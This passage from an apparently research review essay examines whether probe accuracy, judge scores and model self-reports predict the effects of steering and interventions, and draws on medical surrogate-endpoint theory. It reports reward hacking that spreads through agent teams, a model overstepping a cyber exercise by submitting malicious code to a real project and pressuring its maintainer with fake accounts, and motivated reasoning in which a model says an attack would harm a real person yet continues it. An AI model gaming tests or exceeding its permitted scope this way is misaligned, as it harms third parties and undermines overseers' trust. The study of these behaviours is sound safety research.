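The matrix $J$ describes how small changes in the activation change the model's output logits, so $Jv$ is the change in the logits. The list $r$ has a 1 for each token related to the concept and a 0 for every other token. The standard deviations $\sigma_p$ and the correlation weight each token by its current probability $p$. The formula holds because, under softmax, the change in the concept's probability is the covariance between $r$ and $Jv$, which equals the product of their standard deviations and their correlation.

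Shafran and Geva call the three factors capacity, responsiveness and alignment. *Capacity* is how much the step changes the output. The best probe in the two-coordinate example has almost no capacity. *Responsiveness* depends only on the context, and is low when the concept is very unlikely or almost certain. It is 0.01 when the related tokens have a total probability of 1 in 10,000, and 0.5 when their total probability is 1 in 2. *Alignment* is how closely the change in the output matches the concept, and it can be negative.

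They tested the formula on 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Steering had a strong effect only when all three factors were high. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84 per cent and low responsiveness by 95 per cent, while low alignment could make the model express the concept less. Some of this follows from the formula, since any product is small when one factor is. But the experiment also showed that steps of realistic size behave roughly as the small-step formula predicts, and that the factors vary separately in real text.

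Most directions have very little capacity. A median of 23 to 47 effective directions, depending on the model, or about 1 per cent of the available dimensions, accounted for nearly all the output's sensitivity to changes in the activations. Difference-in-means directions had 26 per cent more capacity than linear probe directions.

The best direction for promoting a concept also changed with the context. In most of the models, the best directions for the same concept in two contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2, even in later layers. When a direction from one context was used in another, it had at most 40 per cent of the alignment of the best direction there. A fixed vector therefore cannot do well in every context, however accurate it is as a probe.

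Shafran and Geva then trained *causal probes*, which are ordinary linear probes restricted to the 128 directions with the greatest capacity, out of several thousand. Median accuracy fell from 93.8 to 90.4 per cent, but the steering score, which combines expression of the concept with fluency, rose by a median of 118 per cent for Gemma, 57 per cent for Qwen, 23 per cent for Mistral and 17 per cent for Llama.

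This is good evidence that ordinary probes get a little of their accuracy from directions that are nearly useless for control. But steering with causal probes often worked about as well as steering with the plain difference in means, which is much simpler to compute, so a developer who only wants to steer may not need a probe.

### When system and user instructions conflict

In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) directly tested the formula's best-separating direction. They gave models contradictory instructions, such as a developer's system prompt asking for JSON and a user asking for plain prose. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in only 10 per cent of these conflicts. The researchers trained probes to predict which instruction it would follow, using its activations from just before it answered.

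The inverse-covariance direction reached 97 per cent balanced accuracy at its best layer, compared with 92 per cent for logistic regression and 81 per cent for the difference in means. The difference in means barely outperformed a classifier given only the type of conflict and the prompt wording, which reached 80 per cent. The best-separating direction was nearly perpendicular to the difference in means, with an average cosine similarity of 0.02. The similarity is 0.74 in the two-coordinate example, so noise cancellation may matter far more in a real model.

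They tested steering on four of the conflicts by adding various directions at layer 12, where the best-separating direction separated the two outcomes most strongly. They excluded broken outputs from the score. Otherwise, one setting would have seemed to raise compliance to 28 per cent, even though 98 per cent of its outputs were repetitive loops.

| Direction added | Compliance with the system prompt |
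|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Best-separating direction | 15.6% |
| Logistic regression probe for one conflict, strength 5 | 11–26% |
| Average of the four single-conflict probes, strength 5 | 39.5% |
| Average of the four single-conflict probes, strength 7 | 53.0% |

The best-separating direction barely helped and caused refusals and repetition. The direction that worked was an average of four probes, so the experiment doesn't show that probes are useless for steering. Averaging may keep what the four probes share and dilute what is specific to JSON or to past tense, though Balp-Straffon and colleagues don't establish this. They also didn't steer with the difference in means, which does better in the two-coordinate example, so the experiment doesn't test whether it would have done better here.

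The evidence covers one model and four conflicts about format and style. Each conflict was tested with the instructions assigned both ways round, making eight cases, and even the best direction failed in two of them.

### Can separation predict which behaviours are steerable?

Separation may also be a poor guide to which behaviours will respond to steering. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tested 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, from double spacing to sycophancy to impersonating Marie Curie. For each one, they took the average activation on examples of the behaviour and subtracted the average on contrasting examples. The distance between the two groups had almost no correlation (−0.045) with how strongly the steered model showed the behaviour.

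With 50 behaviours, a true correlation above about 0.25 would be unlikely to produce this result. But the test used the distance between averages, which doesn't account for noise and so isn't the same as probe accuracy. It also used the trait's final score rather than the change from the unsteered model, so a trait the model already showed could score highly even if steering did nothing.

The type of behaviour seemed to matter more. Steering scored 90.8 out of 100 for personality traits, slightly above prompting the same model, but 51.4 for public figures, where prompting scored 89.1. Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can shift a disposition but can't supply the facts needed to imitate someone like Marie Curie. They also found that larger sets of examples improved steering while reducing the distance between the averages, probably because the averages became less noisy. Choosing vectors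 by distance alone would therefore have favoured the smaller sets, which steered less well.

### Speech models

In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) studied a case where the property a probe detects differs from the desired outcome. Speech recognisers make more errors for some groups of speakers than for others. If a probe can detect a speaker's group from the activations, moving those activations towards a group with fewer errors might reduce the recogniser's errors for that speaker. They tested this on three recognisers, Whisper, HuBERT and Wav2Vec2.

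The probes predicted speakers' recorded sex or gender very well, with F1 scores between 0.92 and 0.94. Edits could also change what a probe at the next layer detected, but they hardly changed the number of transcription errors.

| Edit | Clips the next probe assigned to the target group | Change in word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper, sex or gender | 5.5% → 99.9% | −0.24 points |
| HuBERT, teens towards forties | 17.9% → 98.5% | −0.44 points |
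| HuBERT, Spanish towards English speakers | 2.8% → 47.2% | −0.68 points |
| Wav2Vec2, male towards female | 8.1% → 99.9% | +0.12 points |

The edit with the smallest effect on the probe had the largest benefit, though that benefit was measured on only 36 clips. The edit closed less than a tenth of the 8.7-point gap between Spanish and English speakers. Bourrel and colleagues chose these edits after an exploratory search, so even the small benefits are probably somewhat overstated.

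They also tested whether probe accuracy predicts where steering works best. At each of the 25 positions in the network where they could read activations, they compared the probe's accuracy with the best improvement from steering there. In Whisper, the rank correlation for sex or gender was 0.004. The probe was most accurate at position 9, and steering worked best at position 23. In HuBERT, the correlation for age was 0.64, with the probe most accurate at position 13 and steering most effective at position 12.

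The two results involve different properties as well as different models. Whisper's error rates for men and women differed by only 0.8 points, so steering had little to correct, and chance may have decided which position came out best. The near-zero correlation is therefore weak evidence that probe accuracy is uninformative in Whisper. HuBERT had a gap of nearly 10 points between teenagers and people in their forties, and its result suggests that accuracy can sometimes narrow the search for a good layer. The improvements were too small to matter to users in either model.

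The most likely reason for the small effects is that a speaker's group doesn't cause most of the errors. Recording quality, speaking speed and sentence difficulty also differ between groups, and an edit can change the information that reveals a speaker's age without changing any of these.

### Predicting a correct answer and producing one

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) found a similar gap for correctness in a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times for every token. On logic puzzles, a probe applied to the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, before the model had stated an answer, predicted with an AUC of 0.76 whether the answer would be right. The model's own token probabilities had an AUC of 0.52.

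Kirin then tried seven ways of choosing a direction that would make the model answer correctly more often, using probes from earlier work on the same model:

- the probe's weights
- the difference between the average activations for successful and unsuccessful answers
- the probe's direction, rescaled to suit the size of the activations
- the gradient of a probe's score
- a small trained module derived from a classifier
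- a module trained to make the correct answer more likely
- a module trained by reinforcement learning on the success of whole answers

None of the edits consistently raised the success rate. The steering mechanism was working, since the edits changed the model's outputs and stronger edits changed them more. The module trained by reinforcement learning did no better than a random direction on 12 new tasks, although its reward rose during training. The tests were small and could easily have missed a modest benefit.

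Noise cancellation can't be the whole explanation, because the difference in means failed too. More fundamentally, there may be no direction for "correct". Kirin compares the probe to a fuel gauge and writes that "pushing the needle did not fill the tank." A model about to make a mistake may show signs of it, such as rushing to a conclusion, but removing those signs doesn't supply the missing step in the proof.

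### Cases where probe directions do steer

Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, got much better results with probes for happiness, interest, focus and impulsivity. To test whether a language model's ratings of its own state match its activations, they first had to check that their probes were valid. They tested eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, which gave 32 pairs of model and concept.

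For each pair, the model answered 20 user messages twice at each of three steering strengths, once with the probe's direction added and once with it subtracted. A language-model judge then chose, for example, which of the two answers sounded happier. The judge picked the intended answer more often than chance in all 32 pairs, with a median rate of 82 per cent. The effect grew with steering strength in 30 pairs. Steering also moved the model's numerical rating of its own state in the expected direction in 25 pairs.

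The two exceptions were impulsivity in the smallest Llama model and in a Qwen model. Both probes separated the test texts better than the median probe, so a developer couldn't have spotted these cases from the separation score. Steering still worked better than chance in both, at 68 and 75 per cent.

The way Martorell and Bianchi built their probes probably helped. They divided the mean difference in each coordinate by that coordinate's noise variance but ignored the correlations between coordinates, so their probes couldn't subtract one coordinate from another to cancel shared noise. In the two-coordinate example, this method gives exactly the mean-difference direction, with 69 per cent accuracy and a full unit of effect.

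The task was also well suited to steering. The models had written the probes' training texts themselves, under instructions to be happy or sad, so they could already produce both kinds of text. The outcome was tone, which is very close to what the probes measured and much easier to change than the number of errors in a transcript or the validity of a proof.

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) present a harder positive case because their outcome was factual accuracy. They trained probes to distinguish correct from incorrect answers in TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The probes reached AUCs between 0.80 and 0.97 across 11 models.

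They then added or subtracted the probe's direction while Qwen2-7B answered 617 questions. The error rate was 56 per cent without steering, 61 per cent with steering towards "incorrect" and 52 per cent with equally strong steering towards "correct". The difference between the two steered rates was 9.1 percentage points, compared with −0.8 for random directions. In six models, including this one, the difference was between 2.8 and 10 points.

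The controls make this convincing evidence that the direction affects the answers. But although the probe had an AUC of 0.94, it gave its developers only modest control over the model's behaviour. About 5 points of the swing come from making the model worse, and the best setting lowered the error rate by only about 4 points, from 56 per cent.

Cho and colleagues also found a possible reason why the direction worked. After reducing the activations to between two and eight dimensions, they could classify an answer by checking whether its activation was closer to the average for correct answers or for incorrect ones. This rule did about as well as a trained probe, and methods that accounted for the shape of the noise did no better. In this respect, the property is less like the two-coordinate example, where most of the accuracy comes from cancelling noise.

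They also report that erasing the direction reduced detection to chance in all five models tested, which shows that the probe needs the direction. Amnesic probing also tests whether the model's own answers change after the erasure. Here, the evidence that the model uses the direction comes from the steering experiment.

### Detecting past behaviour and predicting future behaviour

A probe may also fail to control behaviour because it detects the behaviour too late. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (Kortukov, Komorowski et al., 2026) distinguishes *detection features*, which reflect behaviour already present in the text, from *prediction features*, which indicate what the model is likely to do later. Steering vectors usually come from completed answers, so they probably capture detection features.

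The study measured future behaviour by stopping four reasoning models after each sentence and generating ten continuations from that point. Each sentence's label was the share of continuations that ended in a given behaviour, such as complying with a harmful request. Linear probes trained on these labels predicted the more likely outcome with 64 to 91 per cent accuracy. Probes trained only on final answers did much worse during the reasoning, although the gap narrowed closer to the answer.

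The comparison shows that a probe's accuracy on completed answers is a poor predictor of its accuracy before the decision. It doesn't prove that the model has two separate internal features, because a probe trained only on final answers has no training examples from the middle of an argument, and this alone could explain much of its poor performance.

Kortukov and colleagues then controlled the models without editing any activations. At each step, the model wrote several candidate sentences, a probe estimated how likely each was to lead to the behaviour, and the system kept the sentence with the highest or lowest estimate. With an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the share of answers in which the model chose a smaller immediate reward fell from 46 to 5 per cent or rose to 89 per cent, depending on the direction of control. These probes were slightly more flexible than those in the main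 prediction test.

On the same model, choosing sentences was stronger than ordinary activation steering for three of six behaviours, about equal for one and slightly weaker for two. In that comparison, activation steering could spoil at most a tenth of the answers. With QwQ-32B, activation steering was usually stronger. With gpt-oss-20b, activation steering was stronger for three behaviours but broke almost every answer for the other three, where choosing sentences still worked.

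Choosing sentences is best-of-N selection on a small scale, so it has the same limit. The probe can choose a suitable sentence only if the model writes one. Selection raised the share of gpt-oss-20b's answers that showed wealth-seeking behaviour from only 8 per cent to 25 per cent, and the DeepSeek model's share from 43 to 81 per cent. As a side effect, 18 per cent of the gpt-oss-20b answers in that test no longer followed the required format.

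### When accuracy is enough

Control by selection only requires that a probe can read the property. The probe ranks sentences the model has already written, so it can work even if the later layers don't use the direction it reads. The same is true of a monitor that raises an alarm, or a system that declines to answer when a probe predicts a mistake.

Kirin's probes were more useful for selecting answers than for steering. When the system could decline 30 per cent of the logic questions, a probe applied to the reasoning up to the final answer line raised accuracy on the rest to 92.6 per cent, compared with 88.4 per cent for simple features such as answer length. The probe was also used to choose among finished answers. In 39 groups of four that contained both right and wrong answers, it picked a right one 34 times, while random choice would have averaged 23. But a method that used only visible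 features, such as length and whether the answer was complete, picked a right one 35 times. Developers therefore need to compare a probe with the simplest alternative as well as with chance.

A probe's accuracy is enough only if it holds in actual use. Cho and colleagues' probes, trained on TruthfulQA alone, had an average AUC between 0.39 and 0.66 (0.5 is chance) on three other sets of questions. On a further set, HaluEval, they scored between 0.18 and 0.47, so they tended to rate wrong answers above right ones. Training on several datasets raised the average on the three sets to between 0.73 and 0.91 for instruction-tuned models. Even these figures come from answers the researchers supplied rather than ones the models wrote.

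A probe that relies on a side effect can also stop working when the side effect disappears. In a second set of Kirin's logic puzzles, the early probe scored the correct answer above an incorrect answer to the same question 71 per cent of the time. This rose to 76 per cent when the incorrect answer reached its conclusion sooner than the correct one, and fell to 52 per cent in the other pairs. The probe was apparently detecting haste, which helps identify the model's wrong answers only when they are hastier than its correct ones.

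## Parts that pass alone and fail together

Even accurate scores for every part of a system don't measure whether the parts fail on the same cases or how they affect one another when combined.

### Checks that share their mistakes

Take two checks for bad answers, each of which misses 10 per cent of them. If their errors are independent, a bad answer gets past both only 1 per cent of the time. In general, if each check has a miss rate of $p$ and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the share of bad answers that both miss is

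$$p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

With $p=0.1$, this is 5.5 per cent at a correlation of 0.5. At a correlation of 1 it is 10 per cent, so adding the other check does not help.

At a correlation of 0.5, each check misses 55 per cent of the bad answers that get past the other one. This matters in training because a policy that learns to exploit one judge produces answers which that judge misses. Another judge may then miss more than half of them, even if it missed only 10 per cent in its own test. This may be why the policy in Liu, Yu and colleagues' experiment fooled the gold judge as well as the training judge. Adding judges doesn't necessarily help. If 5 per cent of bad answers fool every language model, ten language-model judges will still let through at least 5 per cent.

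Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistake, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards with 349 and 71 models. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on average on the larger leaderboard, compared with 13 per cent for random choice. On the smaller one, the figures were 60 and 33 per cent.

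Using models from different companies reduces shared errors, but perhaps not by much. Models from the same company agreed on their errors about 7 percentage points more often on the larger leaderboard and 2 points more often on the smaller one, after accounting for accuracy and other factors. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, so two excellent judges may share more mistakes than two mediocre ones. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

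These percentages cannot be used as $\rho$ in the formula, because they measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, while $\rho$ depends on how often both are wrong. Random choice is also a weak baseline, because some wrong options seem plausible to nearly all models and people.

However, a judge that compares answers with its own will accept a wrong answer if it made the same mistake. Suppose such a judge gets 80 per cent of questions right and grades a model that gets 60 per cent right. If their errors are independent and each question has three wrong options, the model would score about 51 per cent, because the judge would reject many of its right answers. If the model instead errs on three quarters of the questions the judge gets wrong, and they choose the same wrong answer in 60 per cent of those shared errors, its score rises to 64 per cent.

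Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. So a judge of the finished policy should probably not share the policy's lineage, even though the reward models in RewardBench 2 worked best when they did.

They also simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. With language models, about 20 per cent got none, the share expected with only five or six independent firms. Some of this agreement may be correct, since a few applicants may suit none of the jobs. Some firms will also have drawn the same model, which would make their rankings agree.

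### What tests of single agents miss

Errors can also become correlated because agents see each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with six commercial models. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to get around the tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed or report the problem. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it broke the rule to pass the faulty test.

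Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's code. An automatic check labelled code in the record as accepted if it passed the tests. When the record contained a cheat that had been accepted, 94 per cent of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4 per cent when the record contained only honest work.

A team can therefore cheat often even if single agents rarely do. If each of 16 agents has a 7 per cent chance of cheating at first, there is a 69 per cent chance that at least one will, and the others may then copy it. The real chance is probably lower because agents cheat more on some problems than on others, so instances of cheating tend to occur together.

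It is less clear how much of this is due to teammates. The team instructions, but not those for single agents, included a sentence stating that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 per cent of team agents cheated. Later experiments separated the effect of the sentence from that of the teammates. The figures below all come from one model, gpt-5.6-luna, though the experiments used somewhat different sets of problems.

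| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty team record, without the acceptance sentence | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| The acceptance sentence, working alone | 30 of 68 (44%) |
| An accepted cheat, presented as its own earlier attempt | 72 of 84 (86%) |
| An accepted cheat, presented as a teammate's | 84 of 84 (100%) |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had judged it | 59 of 172 (34%) |

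The sentence alone accounts for a large part of the increase, and an accepted cheat had nearly as much effect when the agent thought it was its own work. Vaid's conclusion that tests of agents in isolation miss a socially driven kind of misalignment is true of tests in which the agent sees only the problem. But a tester could have found most of this behaviour with a single agent by putting an accepted cheat among its files, as Vaid did in many of the experiments. Ordinary single-agent tests seem to have missed the behaviour more because they leave out the context in which agents work than because it is peculiar to groups.

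The AI reviewer did its own job well, approving only 1 of the 172 cheats it read. However, the rejected code stayed in the record, and 34 per cent of the agents who then saw it cheated, probably because they could still learn from it how to pass the faulty test. The reviewer would presumably have rejected most of their cheats too, but the system would still have lost a good deal of honest work.

The effect of a warning also depended on the rest of the system. When an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test and the rule, 20 per cent of agents still cheated if the earlier cheat had no label, but 82 per cent did if the automatic check had labelled it as accepted. Anyone who tested the warning without the automatic check would have greatly overestimated how well it worked.

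The effect of one accepted cheat in the record varied widely between models. It raised cheating from 44 to 96 per cent for gpt-5.6-luna, from 9 to 86 per cent for gpt-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This result may not hold for other Claude models or other tasks. Vaid notes that another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, found that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

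To test how far cheating could spread, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Where honest agents posted no warnings, cheating rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later.

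These network figures come from a single programming problem. On Vaid's other problem, none of the 3,055 submissions was a cheat, despite the planted cheater. The comparison between neighbours is also weaker evidence than the experiments with planted records, because Vaid controlled only where the first cheat appeared. Agents sometimes cheat for other reasons. In a separate experiment, 14 per cent cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, and none did after seeing an empty record.

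An agent that had seen an accepted cheat was also more likely to cheat on its next problem, even when the record for that problem was empty. Within one conversation, 70 per cent cheated on the new problem, compared with 32 per cent of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. Starting a new conversation therefore removed most of the effect, but a system with a long shared memory wouldn't get that benefit.

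### Judging an action and carrying it out

A single model can correctly say that an action is unacceptable and still take it. Developers often ask models whether an action would be acceptable, because this is much easier than giving them the chance to act.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) found a serious example in its own cybersecurity tests. In July 2026, it gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The model went beyond the exercise by submitting malicious code to a real software project and creating fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI reported that no real-world harm resulted.

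According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The tests gave it internet access, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. Arghire reported in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) that Anthropic considered the behaviour severe.

During the attack, Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character in the exercise. If it attacked only because it lacked the facts, better information should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by recreating the situation without internet access. They started from a summary of the model's earlier work, like those that replace the full history when a task gets too long, and added up to 16 clarifications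 indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it about the attack.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but its behaviour didn't change. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, counting runs in which it only made preparations. When the researchers added a section that told it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25. The explicit prohibition therefore worked in most runs, although the facts in the clarifications should have led Mythos 5 to the same conclusion.

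A likely reason is that a question about harm makes the model consider harm. In the middle of a task, an agent has to raise the question without prompting, answer it correctly and then act on the answer. A direct question tests only whether it can answer correctly. Models explicitly reasoned about harm to real people or systems in only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs where they attacked, depending on the model. Some attacked even after doing so.

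The answer can also change as the task goes on. When Järviniemi and colleagues questioned Mythos 5 after each turn, it claimed increasingly often that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence didn't support this. They collected 15 kinds of invalid argument from models' answers, all favouring simulation. In one, the model inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for AI coding assistants, even though many human programmers use such assistants.

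Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and suggest that training may have favoured conclusions that let a model finish its task. They acknowledge that their evidence for this cause is indirect because they lacked details of the training. They say Anthropic found a similar bias when it investigated a separate incident involving the same model.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in circumstances where they answered that it would harm real people. Only Opus 5.5 never continued it. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

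They also tested eight models in 100 new simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60 per cent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, while the rates for the other six ranged from 0 to 8 per cent. Anthropic's newer models had much lower rates than Mythos 5, but they also suspected more often that they were in an alignment test, so their low rates may reflect safer behaviour, better recognition of tests or both. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89 per cent of runs it stated that its tools' responses were fabricated.

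### Asking models about their dispositions

Questionnaires are a quick way to estimate how a model tends to behave, such as how willing it is to take risks. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same internal change affects both what a model reports about itself and what it does. They steered four open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters while the models answered two personality and risk questionnaires and played two gambling games. In one game, the player turns over cards for points and risks a loss with each card. In the other, the player pumps up a balloon, and each pump earns more but may burst it.

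Kocielnik and colleagues built the steering directions from four kinds of material. The table gives the median effect of each kind, in standard deviations of the effect of random directions. They treated effects above 3.5 as real.

| Source of the direction | Effect on behaviour | Effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| General personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |
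| The model's own choices in a game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in a game | 6.2 | 6.9 and 33.4 on the two questionnaires |

Directions from personality descriptions made the models describe themselves as bigger risk-takers without making them take more risks. Directions from the models' own choices made them take more risks but didn't change their self-descriptions in the same way. Task instructions affected both, but about two thirds of their effect on behaviour disappeared when the researchers removed surface features, such as a preference for larger quantities. The researchers also combined directions to push self-report and behaviour in opposite ways, and 69 to 89 per cent of these combinations worked.

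A developer who steered a model towards caution and checked the result with a questionnaire could see clearly better scores while the model took the same risks as before. Martorell and Bianchi changed both behaviour and self-ratings, but the behaviour was only the tone of an answer.

The games may also be a poor measure of a general attitude to risk. Directions derived from a model's choices in one game kept only 7 per cent of their effect in the other, so they may encode something as narrow as a tendency to turn over more cards. If so, the questionnaire fails to predict a habit specific to one game, and it might better predict risk-taking across many situations.

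Steering shows that self-report and behaviour can change separately, but it doesn't measure how well an unaltered model's answers predict its choices. Kocielnik and colleagues cite earlier prompting studies in which models' stated intentions for a specific task matched their behaviour only within the same session, and only for behaviours the models could deliberately control.

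## How to test whether a part's score predicts the outcome

Questionnaire answers, reward model accuracy and explained variance are all *surrogates*, measurements that stand in for an outcome that is slower, rarer or more expensive to observe. Medical researchers have studied surrogates for decades, because a trial that counts deaths can take many years. In *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, Fleming and DeMets (1996) give tumour shrinkage, cholesterol and blood pressure as examples. They state that a surrogate works only if a treatment's effect on it reliably predicts the treatment's effect on the patient's health.

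### The heartbeat trial and the surrogate paradox

People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors in the 1980s gave them drugs that suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. Its researchers enrolled patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress and randomly assigned each to a drug or a placebo. Journal Watch summarised the final results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking them had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo. The drugs suppressed the extra beats, the surrogate for the risk of sudden death, but raised the death rate from 3.5 to 8.3 per cent.

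A later review, *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, argues that doctors then applied this result too broadly, to patients with kinds of heart disease that the trial hadn't covered. Whether a surrogate fails or succeeds in a trial, the result is evidence mainly about the treatments and patients in that trial.

Hua Chen, Zhi Geng and Jinzhu Jia named the most extreme failure the *surrogate paradox* in *Criteria for surrogate end points* (2007). A treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate improves the outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. Suppose suppressing extra beats saves 2 patients in 100, but the drug kills 7 in 100 in some other way, for a net 5 more deaths per 100. CAST fits the definition only if suppressing extra beats itself helps patients, which the trial couldn't show.

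A high correlation doesn't rule out the paradox. Baker and Kramer (2003), in *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make*, showed that a treatment can move the surrogate and the outcome in opposite directions even when the two are perfectly correlated among treated patients and among untreated ones. One of their examples is adenomas, bowel growths that sometimes become cancer. Suppose 40 per cent of untreated people have adenomas and a tenth of them get cancer, so the cancer rate is 4 per cent. A drug might reduce the share with adenomas to 30 per cent but mostly prevent the harmless ones and make the rest more dangerous. If a fifth of the people who still had adenomas got cancer, the rate would rise to 6 per cent. Training a model against a probe for dishonesty could have a similar effect if it removed crude lies and encouraged subtle ones.

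### Prentice's criterion

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. A measurement is a surrogate only if a test of whether the treatment affects it is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true outcome. His main condition for this is

$$\lambda(t\mid S(t),x)=\lambda(t\mid S(t))$$

where $\lambda$ is the rate at which the outcome, such as death, occurs at time $t$, $S(t)$ is the surrogate's history up to that time, and $x$ is the treatment. Once we know the surrogate's history, knowing the treatment tells us nothing more about the patient's risk. The surrogate must also be related to the outcome, and the treatment's effects through it must not cancel out exactly.

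For a reward model, the equivalent condition is that answers with the same reward are equally good on average, whichever policy wrote them. Reward hacking breaks it because the answers of a policy that has learned to exploit the reward model are worse than the original policy's answers with the same reward.

Prentice's own example shows how hard the condition is to meet. He considered using a diagnosis of advanced breast cancer as a surrogate for death from breast cancer in trials of screening. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that women without such a diagnosis have almost no risk of dying from the disease. It also has to be narrow enough that screened and unscreened women have the same risk after the diagnosis. Broadening the definition makes the first requirement easier to meet but the second harder.

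He also stressed that a surrogate is valid only for the treatments under comparison. Smoking could be a surrogate for lung cancer in a trial of educational programmes, but not in a trial of drugs meant to prevent the cancer directly. The guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use.

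### Comparing effects across many trials

Medical researchers now often test a surrogate by collecting many randomised trials and checking whether the treatments that improved the surrogate most also improved the outcome most. Buyse, Saad and colleagues, in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (2022), contrast this with the more common check of whether patients who do well on the surrogate also do well on the outcome.

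The two checks can give very different results. Drugs given before surgery make the cancer disappear completely in some patients with operable breast cancer. In 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those whose cancer disappeared had less than half the other patients' rate of later recurrence, death and similar events. But the treatments' effects on disappearance explained only 3 per cent of the variation in their effects on these later events. Survival without recurrence was a much better surrogate for overall survival in one type of breast cancer treated with drugs after surgery. Treatments' effects on it explained 85 per cent of the variation in their effects on overall survival, and using it could cut the length of a trial roughly in half.

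Buyse and colleagues give three reasons why a surrogate can predict patients' outcomes without predicting a treatment's effect on them. Patients with milder disease tend to do well on both the surrogate and the outcome, whatever the treatment. Easy prompts similarly get good answers from almost any model, which raises a judge's overall correlation. The treatment may also affect survival without changing the surrogate. Finally, doctors may respond to a poor surrogate result by treating the patient more aggressively. Developers who add a safeguard whenever a component scores badly would weaken the link between score and outcome in the same way.

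### Four levels of validity

Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, applies this approach to products built on language models. He asks when a company can release a change based on its effect on an offline test score, without first running a live test that randomly gives some users the new version. He distinguishes four claims people make when they call a score valid.

| Level | Claim | Usual evidence |
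|---|---|---|
| Single outputs | The judge gives an answer the same verdict as a person would | Agreement with human labels |
| Across systems | The score ranks different models as people would | Benchmark results compared with human preferences |
| Within one trial | A change affects each user's outcome only through the score | Score and outcome measured for the same users |
| Across interventions | A change's effect on the score predicts its effect on the outcome | A record of many past changes with both effects |

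A decision about a change needs evidence that the part's score predicts the effect of that change on the outcome. A judge can agree with people on 90 per cent of answers and still miss the few differences between the old version and the new one. A benchmark may separate strong models from weak ones without predicting whether a revised prompt will help.

Schultzberg proved that a score can be valid within each trial without being valid across interventions, or the reverse. Four imaginary changes to a customer support chatbot, adapted from his proof, illustrate the first case.

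| Change | Effect on the score | Effect of each extra point on satisfaction | Total effect on satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| B | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | +2 | +0.5 | +1 |
| D | +2 | −0.5 | −1 |

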